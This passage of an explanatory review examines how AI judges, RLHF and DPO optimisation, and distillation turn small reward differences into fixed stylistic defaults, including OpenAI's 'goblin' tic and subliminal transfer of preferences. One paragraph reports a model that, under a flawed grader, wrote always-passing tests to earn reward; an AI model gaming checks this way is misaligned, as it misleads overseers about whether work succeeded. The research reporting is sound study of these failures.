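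Post-training also changed the judges in other ways. As a check, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies whose words were shuffled. When asked which was "better", every judge chose the real story at least 88 percent of the time. When asked which was "more creative", the two base models still chose the real story 95 and 88 percent of the time, but no post-trained judge chose it more than 48 percent of the time. Zephyr's SFT model chose the shuffled copy in 87 percent of pairs, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". The order in which the stories appeared also came to affect the judges' choices more. When asked for the better story, OLMo-2's judge increasingly favoured shorter ones, while Zephyr's increasingly favoured longer ones.

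Developers who use AI judges may have less reason to worry about a growing preference for predictable text than about the effects of length, order and the wording of the question. This finding covers two families of small models. The stories in each pair also came from different stages of training, so the judges may have been responding to something else that training changed rather than to predictability. The researchers tried to build cleaner pairs by raising the temperature and selecting unusual stories, but some of the less predictable stories no longer made sense.

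A larger bias appeared when the choice was between human and AI writing. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by people on Reddit and 100 by five current assistants. Human raters scored the two groups about equally on nine of eleven qualities and slightly favoured the AI stories on authenticity and elaboration. An AI judge that was not told who wrote each story scored the AI stories higher on all eleven, and gave every AI story the maximum of 5 for originality and for creativity. If those two scores were used as a reward, they would not favour any of these AI stories over another, so they could not correct a habit the stories shared.

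That study used only one judge and did not include a base model, so it cannot show whether post-training caused the bias. It also does not conflict with the small effects in OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose judges never compared human stories with AI ones. That study's judge may have responded to polish or to a familiar style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style from the comparison by having ten models rate sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool. When the judges did not know which model had made a selection, they did not favour their own. This suggests that the bias depends on features of the text, although those features could include real quality.

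The choice of judge also affects which habits earn reward. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four AI judges and found that three favoured longer answers while the fourth, Skywork, did not. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, and one of these studies adjusted for answer quality.

Family preference could matter for Olmo 3 Think because its judge, Qwen3 32B, belongs to the same family as the models that wrote many of its SFT examples and the preferred answers for DPO. If Qwen3 32B scores its own family's style more highly, the last stage of training would reinforce habits that Olmo learned in the first two. The judge and its instructions are public, so researchers could test whether it favors lighthouse settings by having it score pairs of stories that differ only in their setting.

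## Optimisation: how small differences in reward become fixed choices

If a reward model scores lighthouse stories slightly higher than other stories, training on that reward can make them much more common. The size of the effect depends on the KL penalty, and for RLHF an exact formula gives it.

### The objective and its optimum

For each prompt x, training looks for the model π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

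Both sums run over all possible answers y. For each answer, π(y | x) is its probability under the model in training, π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the reference model (usually the SFT model), and r(x, y) is its reward. The first sum is the model's average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, which is zero if the two models are identical and grows as their probabilities differ more. The coefficient β converts this divergence into units of reward.

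Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give a short derivation of the best possible π. Because r equals β ln exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) ln[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The product in the denominator is not a probability distribution, since it does not add up to one over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), gives

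π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and the objective becomes −β KL(π‖π*) + β ln Z(x). Training cannot change Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. The ideal result of RLHF is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

For two answers A and B, Z(x) cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β)

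Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is also known. Papers also define β differently. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) writes the coefficient of the penalty as 1/β, so a larger β in that paper means a weaker penalty.

### From 55 percent to 98 percent

Suppose 55 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. A correctly fitted reward model scores A higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The ideal model's odds of writing A rather than B are then the raters' odds, 55 to 45, raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, it writes A 55 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, it writes A about 88 percent of the time, and at β = 0.05, about 98 percent.

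Optimisation also amplifies any exaggeration in the fitted reward in the same way. Majority voting among three raters widened the reward gap from 0.20 to 0.30, which raises the share of A at β = 0.1 from 88 to 95 percent. The gentle tale that horror, comedy and romance readers all ranked second had a reward ln 2 higher than each of the other three stories. If all four stories start out equally likely, the tale gets 40 percent of the probability at β = 1 and 99.7 percent at β = 0.1.

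The penalty allows this because it is small when a model collapses onto an answer that was already common. If the reference model writes A half the time and the trained model always writes it, the KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.069 units of reward. Always writing A raises the average reward by 0.10, so total collapse scores higher than no change, and the 88–12 split scores slightly higher than either. In general, the penalty for collapse onto an answer to which the reference model gives probability p is β ln(1/p), which is smaller the more often the reference model already writes that answer.

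Many answers can share a feature, such as a lighthouse. The formula also applies to a group of answers if exp(r/β) is averaged over its members. This average depends most on the members with the highest rewards. Suppose the reference model sets half its stories in a lighthouse and half in a harbour. Every harbour story scores zero, while half the lighthouse stories score 0.2 and the other half −0.2. The two settings have the same average reward, but at β = 0.1 the ideal model sets 79 percent of its stories in a lighthouse. A setting can therefore become a default because its best stories score well, even if raters do not prefer it on average.

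### Why a nonzero probability does not prevent collapse

The KL penalty does not prevent a model from concentrating almost all its probability on a few answers, although some work treats it as a guarantee against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves in an appendix that the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the trained model cannot collapse onto a few answers. The proof is correct, because the exponential in the formula for π* is never zero, but the conclusion does not follow if collapse means concentration. With the same 55 percent majority and β = 0.01, the ideal model writes B only about once in 500 million answers.

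Even a model trained with no penalty gives every answer some chance, because language models turn their scores into probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero. The penalty affects how small that chance becomes, which depends on β and the gaps in reward.

### Preference collapse and a proposed correction

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a model virtually disregards the preferences of a minority. They show that this can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. A small β is one cause. In their example with β = 0.1, a 70 percent majority becomes more than 99 percent.

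The other route, a lopsided reference model, exists even at β = 1. Suppose the SFT model writes A 99 times as often as B, although 70 percent of raters prefer B. The formula multiplies odds of 99 to 1 by odds of 3 to 7, so the trained model still writes A about 98 percent of the time. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one answer was often overwhelmingly more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences were much less extreme.

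This is weaker evidence of lopsided opinions than it seems. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one, and the researchers suspect that length explains much of the imbalance. Two answers could express equally common opinions and still differ enormously in probability because one is 50 words longer. Measuring how strongly a model favours an opinion or a setting would require adding up the probabilities of all the answers that share it.

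To correct this, Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the model's probabilities match the raters' preferences. They derived a differential equation that any such penalty must satisfy. Apart from terms that do not affect the optimum, its only solution replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −ln π(y | x), which is larger for answers that the model rarely writes. Averaged over answers, this bonus is the model's entropy, a standard measure of variety. The optimal probability of each answer is then its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all answers, which gives 55 to 45 in the example above whatever the reference model preferred. They want such matching only for questions of opinion or taste, since a model should not give a wrong answer 45 percent of the time just because 45 percent of raters chose it.

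The correction failed when Xiao and colleagues applied it directly to text. Almost all sequences of tokens are nonsense, and without a reference model little keeps the trained model away from them. One model repeated the word "thank" for hundreds of tokens. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was about 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They therefore applied the new bonus only to answers whose probability under the reference model was above a chosen threshold, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

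This version reduced the measured mismatch between the model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. However, it did not make the text more varied. In the Llama comparison, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The mismatch measure also compares the probabilities of whole answers, so it has the same problem with length.

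### How typicality bias sharpens the reference model

Preference collapse starts from a gap in reward. Typicality bias could narrow a model's output even among answers that are equally good. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues add α ln π_ref(y | x) to the true reward to represent raters' taste for predictable text. Dividing this term by β and taking the exponential turns it into π_ref raised to the power α/β, so the optimum becomes

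π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same for all and drops out. What remains is the reference model with every probability raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled. With no bias the power is 1, and the answers keep their original proportions.

Suppose the reference model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the probabilities become about 66, 24 and 11 percent. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the power is 6.7, and they become about 97, 3 and 0.2 percent.

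These values are illustrative, not measured settings of any model. The estimate of 0.57 applies to averages per token, and the equivalent weight for a whole answer of 100 tokens is about 0.006. With β = 0.1, the power is only 1.06, and the three answers end up at about 51, 30 and 19 percent. The bias would strongly affect a choice between three names in otherwise identical stories only if β were much smaller.

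The temperature setting also raises probabilities to a power, and a power of 6.7 corresponds to a temperature of about 0.15. For a choice that takes a single token, a user could in principle undo the sharpening by setting the temperature to 6.7. But the setting applies to every token, including those where only one or two continuations make sense, so the text would become incoherent long before the temperature was high enough to restore the three names' original proportions. This may partly explain why text-davinci-002 became incoherent at high temperatures before its output became varied.

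### Why sharpening alone cannot produce a rare default

Raising probabilities to a power greater than one never changes their order. The reference model's most likely answer in a given context gains the most, and rare answers become less likely. If the reference model names a heroine Anna 5 percent of the time and Elara 1 percent, a power of 2 widens Anna's lead from 5:1 to 25:1. This sharpening can explain why a model tells the same familiar joke every time, but not why it prefers a name that the reference model rarely produces.

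A difference in reward can change the order. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, calculate how large it has to be. Two answers end up equally likely when the rarer one has a reward advantage of

β × ln[π_ref(common) / π_ref(rare)]

For Elara and Anna, the required advantage is β ln 5. At β = 1, that is 1.61, which corresponds to 83 percent of raters preferring Elara. At β = 0.1, it is 0.16, or 54 percent of raters, and a 59 percent majority would make Elara between seven and eight times as likely as Anna. Even a name that starts at 0.01 percent would need only a 65 percent majority to become as likely as Anna. So when the penalty is weak, a mild preference for an unusual name is enough to make it the default.

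These figures describe the optimum, but RLHF can reward only what the model writes during training. If a name appears once in 10,000 stories, the reward model may score it only a few times, or never, before training ends.

SFT would remove this obstacle if it made Elara common before RLHF starts. The name is 90 times as frequent in Olmo's post-training fiction as in its pretraining fiction, so it may already be the SFT model's most likely choice when a user asks for a story. If the SFT model gave Elara a probability of 30 percent and Anna 20 percent, raising both to the power of 6.7 would make Elara about 15 times as likely as Anna.

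That calculation depends on a simplification in the sharpening formula, which uses π_ref both for the text that raters find typical and for the model that anchors the KL penalty. In practice, the anchor is usually the SFT model, while *Verbalized Sampling* measures typicality with base models. Keeping them apart gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) × π_base(y | x)^(α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

and the bias can then work against a default that SFT introduced. Suppose the SFT model gives Elara 30 percent and Anna 20, the base model gives them 1 and 5 percent, and α equals β. The bias turns Elara's lead of 3 to 2 into a lead of more than 3 to 1 for Anna. To remain the default in that case, Elara would need a reward advantage or a larger lead from SFT.

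### Collapse among equally rewarded answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards typically gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. The optimum then keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to the other correct answers. They include this in their argument that the objective is designed to collapse, because they want every good answer to be likely. This failure differs from the one in the 55–45 example because the optimum preserves an existing imbalance without making it worse.

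Their own experiment shows that training can make it worse. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally if the format was correct. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favoured. The optimum would have kept the starting model's ratio, so it cannot explain why the other number disappeared unless the starting model already almost never gave it. Nor can it explain the runs that settled on 2, because with equal rewards the optimum never reverses the starting model's ranking.

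Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. They study a simplified model with a separate score for each outcome and no KL penalty. Each training step changes an outcome's score in proportion to

p × (r − average reward)

where p is the outcome's current probability. An answer that the model gives more often receives a larger update, even if another answer is just as good.

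Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 40 and 20 percent, and a wrong answer the other 40. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1, which is 0.4 above the average of 0.6. Training raises the first answer's score at a rate of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the second's at half that rate. When the wrong answer has fallen to 1 percent, the correct ones are at about 88 and 11 percent. When it has fallen to 0.1 percent, they are at about 96 and 4 percent. The ratio between the two correct answers grows from 2 to more than 20, even though they earn the same reward.

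In one demonstration, a program moves through a grid to either of two end points with the same reward. Thirty-five paths lead to the first and seven to the second. If every path were equally likely, the program would reach the first end point 83 percent of the time. After training with GRPO, it reached that end point almost every time, although it had found both early on. When each reward was divided by how often its outcome occurred, the program kept reaching both. A story setting that fits many plots might have a similar advantage over one that fits only a few, though nobody has tested this.

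The paper's claim that collapse is inevitable regardless of the optimisation algorithm is too strong. Its abstract describes a different rule, in which the ratio between two outcomes changes according to their difference in reward. Under that rule, equally rewarded answers would keep the same ratio. It is also unclear how closely either rule describes a language model, because all of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so an update to one affects many others.

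A KL penalty would also change the result. Once the first answer's probability has grown more than the second's relative to the reference model, the penalty pulls it back, and at the optimum the ratio is 2 to 1 again. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty counteracts collapse but argue that it needs careful tuning. With a small β, the penalty is weak, and training may end before it has much effect. That would fit the experiment with 1 and 2, where the model collapsed despite a penalty.

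Training can also stop well short of collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts from WildChat with a Skywork reward model. The average number of distinct kinds of answer per prompt was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after a related algorithm, differences well within the margin of error. The answers did become more similar in meaning, and their diversity score fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. This result is far from the near-certainty that the formula allows at low β, so the optimum is a better guide to the direction of training than to its end point.

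### Whether the form of the penalty matters

The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained model's answers, whereas a forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's answers. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the shape of the target distribution matters more than the choice of divergence, because a flexible model can match a target with two peaks using either form. Many researchers expect the reverse form to settle on one peak and the forward form to cover all of them, but they say this holds only for models too simple to represent several peaks, such as a single bell curve.

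The choice still affects the target. For a forward penalty, they derive the optimum

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The table applies both formulas to the 55 percent majority, again with two answers that start out equally likely.

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 / 45 | 55 / 45 |
| 0.1 | 88 / 12 | 81 / 19 |
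| 0.05 | 98 / 2 | 89 / 11 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9999 / under 0.0001 | 98 / 2 |

Both penalties let the majority's answer dominate as β falls. But the minority's share shrinks exponentially under the reverse penalty and only about in proportion to β under the forward one, so the choice of penalty matters a good deal when reward gaps are small and the penalty is weak. When rewards are equal, both penalties have the same optimum, which preserves the reference model's proportions.

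Other researchers attribute more of the problem to the divergence. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of variety to the reverse KL divergence that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises, which concentrates a model on some high-probability regions of the target. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also treats the choice as a neglected key to the problem in training with verifiable rewards. These views are partly compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument. A reverse KL divergence could make a model miss part of a varied target when training is short, while a target with one dominant answer would cause collapse however well the model matched it.

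### DPO and training without a penalty

DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for π* gives the reward that would make any given model optimal:

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Z(x) cancels because both answers have the same prompt, and training minimises

−ln σ(β ln[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)])

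where A is the preferred answer, B is the rejected one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If the data contain 55 votes for A and 45 for B, the loss is lowest when the difference inside the brackets is 0.20. At β = 0.1, this again gives 88 and 12 percent for two answers that start out equal.

Most pairs in a preference dataset have only one recorded choice, however. With a single choice, widening the gap between A and B always lowers the loss, whatever the value of β. The length of training and the way the model generalises from other pairs, some of which may favour the opposite choice, then limit the gap. In the pairs for Olmo 3 Think, the preferred answer always came from the larger of two Qwen models, so none recorded a split vote. If a habit consistently distinguished the two models, little in that data would have counteracted a preference for or against it.

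The DPO loss also depends only on the relative probability of A and B. The loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as B's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then moves to answers outside the pair, and the loss does not specify which ones. In RLHF, by contrast, the model writes new answers during training, and the reward model scores them.

Without a KL penalty, the best strategy is to write only the answer with the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues note that a 51 percent majority preference would then become 100 percent. If several answers tie for the highest reward, any split of probability among them is equally good, and which one dominates depends on the starting model and the course of training. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, and for general chat prompts a Qwen model scored the answers from 0 to 1. If the Qwen model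 gave a lighthouse story 0.82 and a harbour story 0.80, Olmo would maximise its reward by writing the lighthouse story every time. If both scored 0.80, the setting Olmo already wrote more often could still come to dominate.

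## How a habit spreads across contexts and models

A reward that applies to only a few of a model's conversations can change how it writes in all the others. OpenAI described such a case in April 2026, after its models had used goblins in their metaphors for months.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The post gives no starting rates, so these figures don't show how common the words were.

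The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that mentions of the creatures were especially common in conversations with users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. Its system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) described a playful mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

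A prompt that asks for playfulness might lead a model to mention goblins without any special training, so OpenAI also examined its reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2 percent of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher.

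That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures during training rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. This would happen if training added 1.1 to the model's internal score for "goblin" in every context, which would make a rare use of the word about three times as likely. A rate of 1 percent under the Nerdy prompt would become about 3 percent, and a rate of 0.01 percent elsewhere would become 0.03 percent. The habit would have spread to every context but still be far more visible under the Nerdy prompt.

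OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training by then, and employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder, it banned talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

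The habit also appeared outside Codex. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, plotted the use of creature words by successive GPT models and said it had no such instruction on its side. OpenAI's figures also show that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality.

### Correlation and intervention in the goblin case

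Most of OpenAI's evidence is correlational. The audit shows that creature answers tended to earn more reward, but those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The 76.2 percent figure is the share of datasets in which the difference was positive, and it doesn't show how large the difference was. A small difference could still matter, because optimisation can turn a slight advantage into a strong default. The parallel rise with and without the Nerdy prompt is consistent with the habit spreading from one to the other, but another part of training could have raised both.

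The only intervention with a reported result is the retirement of Nerdy, which OpenAI says reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking. This changed the model's prompts but not its training, so it confirms that the prompt increased goblin mentions but doesn't show that the reward taught the model to make them. Testing the reward would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and OpenAI reports no such comparison.

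Results from later models could show whether the new filters worked, but *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found few comparable measurements for the newest models from any company. The review covers research, company documents and user reports up to 1 October 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. For Astra, it cites individual impressions, including one user's view that its prose was denser than that of earlier models. An OpenAI note on GPT-6 Sol and Luna discusses stock terminology and awkward phrasing, but it relies on selected examples and gives no overall rate.

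### How far a habit travels from its training prompt

A controlled experiment inspired by the goblins gives better evidence that a habit can spread beyond the context in which a model learned it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer ordinary requests while always including the word "goblin". They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on these answers, with the same system prompt before every example, and tested the fine-tuned models under other prompts.

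After training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0 percent of answers with that prompt and 39.4 percent with other prompts. The figures for Llama were 60.1 and 50.5 percent. When the training prompt instead described a "Playful Mentor", a character much like Nerdy, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt. The model mentioned goblins 61.9 percentage points more often under it than under others.

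Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how close a prompt's character is to the model's default assistant. They measured closeness by comparing the model's internal activations under each prompt before fine-tuning. Across 15 training prompts and four habits, habits tended to spread less when the prompt was farther from the default, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The habits that spread also depended more on activations at the markers that open the assistant's turn, which every chat contains. Those that did not spread depended more on activations at the system prompt.

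This seems to predict that a goblin habit learned under Nerdy would stay confined to Nerdy, and it largely did, given the 78-fold difference in ChatGPT. But earlier training can make a habit spread more widely. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained the same habit under a different prompt. The earlier training reduced the gap between the training prompt and the others from 63.5 points to 4.8. Teaching goblins first also helped sycophancy, an unrelated habit, spread more widely, reducing its gap from 20.7 points to 7.4. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, so experiments with a single round may understate how widely their habits spread.

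The goblin experiments used SFT, whereas OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, on coding problems with a flawed grader. Qwen3-4B could earn full reward by writing a test function that always passed. After training under a programmer prompt, it cheated in 49.8 percent of its answers with that prompt and 53.6 percent with a prompt that forbade cheating.

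Developers can limit this spread. Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept the model's answers under its default prompt close to those it gave before training. Cheating fell to at most 0.2 percent under every prompt, and the model kept most of its accuracy gain. In the SFT experiment, a similar penalty cut goblins under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 percent in Qwen and from 50.5 to 6.1 percent in Llama, with no loss under the training prompt.

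### The loop through reused answers

A habit can also pass from one model to the next. Developers often use a model's own answers as SFT examples for its successor, and rewarded answers are natural candidates. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

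In this loop, reward makes a habit more common, while accurate copying keeps it at the same level. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers mention a goblin, and the reward doubles the odds that such an answer ends up in the next model's training data. If each model copies its data accurately, the share rises to about 2 percent after one round and 24 percent after five. If the developer then removes the reward but keeps reusing the answers, the share stays at 24 percent. Lowering it requires changing the data, so OpenAI had good reason to do that as well as remove the reward.

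The loop plausibly explains why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 without a Nerdy personality. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so it may have been exposed to the reward as well as the data. The post does not separate their effects.

Training on answers from another company's model can pass on that model's defaults and opinions, since a student that fits its examples well reproduces the teacher's choices along with its skills. Filtering out a word the teacher favours is a partial defence, because some forms of distillation (training one model to imitate another) give the student more than finished text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. A teacher that mentions bears unusually often can therefore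 make "bear" slightly more likely at thousands of points where the word never appears.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small base models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained a teacher on documents that presented the bear as people's favourite animal and removed references to bears from the student's text, but the student still acquired the preference. The effect dropped sharply but did not disappear when they also removed 43 animal-name tokens from the training loss, which stopped the student learning directly from the teacher's probabilities for those words.

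### Preferences carried by numbers

A preference can even pass through data that seem unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student. A system prompt told the teacher that it loved a particular animal, and the teacher then continued lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and separators, then fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining lists without the system prompt.

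Before this training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers to questions about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it did so in up to 50.4 percent. But the rate dropped to about 13 percent when the researchers removed the standard Qwen system prompt that had been present during training.

Nief and colleagues trained the student with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The preference transferred most strongly with a moderate number of added weights and not at all when they trained the whole model, so they call the transfer an artifact of LoRA. That conclusion is too strong, because Tang and colleagues found transfer after training every weight of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

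Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. A small step toward the teacher's outputs on any subject then tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's own weights changed, so the student can pick up the teacher's other changes too. Part of the signal is in how often each number appears, since a biased teacher uses some numbers slightly more often. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained in Pythia models but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models.

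Tang and colleagues also varied what the teacher and student had in common. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median increase among those students.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
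| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model is not necessary for transfer, but it makes transfer much stronger. Experiments with larger models from different companies mostly agree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction for cats, dogs or tigers. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, compared with 57 to 80 percent for a Qwen student trained on the same lists.

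The same limit seems to apply to skills. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a Qwen student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. It also reports that a student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for its control. Preferences may pass between families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers, since prose offers many more ways to express them. Tang and colleagues cite two studies that found such transfer.

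Subliminal learning is therefore more likely to spread a habit between successive models from one company, which may share a base model, than between competitors' models. It could also make a filter like OpenAI's less effective, because answers with no creature words might still pass on some of the preference if the next model is closely related to the one that wrote them. It is not known whether this happened with goblins.

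### How alike different companies' models are

Stories about lighthouses are one default that competing models share. To measure such similarity more broadly, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from WildChat and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. Each model answered each of the 100 requests 50 times. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical.

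Answers from a single model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o at 0.81. Those two also shared phrases such as "sleek, without compromising" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. In the study's best-known example, most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about time.

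The scores look less dramatic with a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compare them with 0.1 to 0.2, the similarity between answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Using the original study's data, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level the original study treated as a sign of convergence.

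Some convergence remains after this correction, because the original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5 percent of 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models included a river, compared with 90.2 percent of the earlier models' answers. However, time was an unusually favourable example because its metaphors were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

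Neither study shows whether people's answers would be more varied. Time as a river is one of the oldest metaphors, and many people might also choose it if asked for a quick one. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of human answers but did not use it for comparison, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Which questions models choose to answer

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found another kind of agreement when they let 20 models from ten companies choose their own work. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions, chose one from each pair and answered it. Most of the questions came from Quora and fell into nine categories. A tenth category, which the researchers call leisure, consisted of questions designed to elicit the kind of text models write when they can write anything.

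Nearly every model chose leisure questions most often, followed by requests to explain a concept or fix a problem. All 20 models tended to avoid ethical judgements and product recommendations. The median correlation between two models' rankings of the categories was 0.79, where 1 means the same order. For professional tasks, such as those of engineers or estate agents, the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.6.

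The leisure result is partly due to the design, because the researchers built those questions from models' own writing. An AI also worded the questions, and the models generally preferred well-written ones, so they may have chosen these for the prose as much as for the subject. The correlation also covers only ten categories, so it rises when almost every model ranks the same one first.

The models' free writing was very uniform. Each model wrote 20 essays on subjects of its choice, and an AI judge labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative". Memory and attention were the most common themes. But the models made different choices when they had free time with a web browser and a command line. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Models that write similar essays can therefore behave quite differently in another setting.

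### Competing explanations for the similarity

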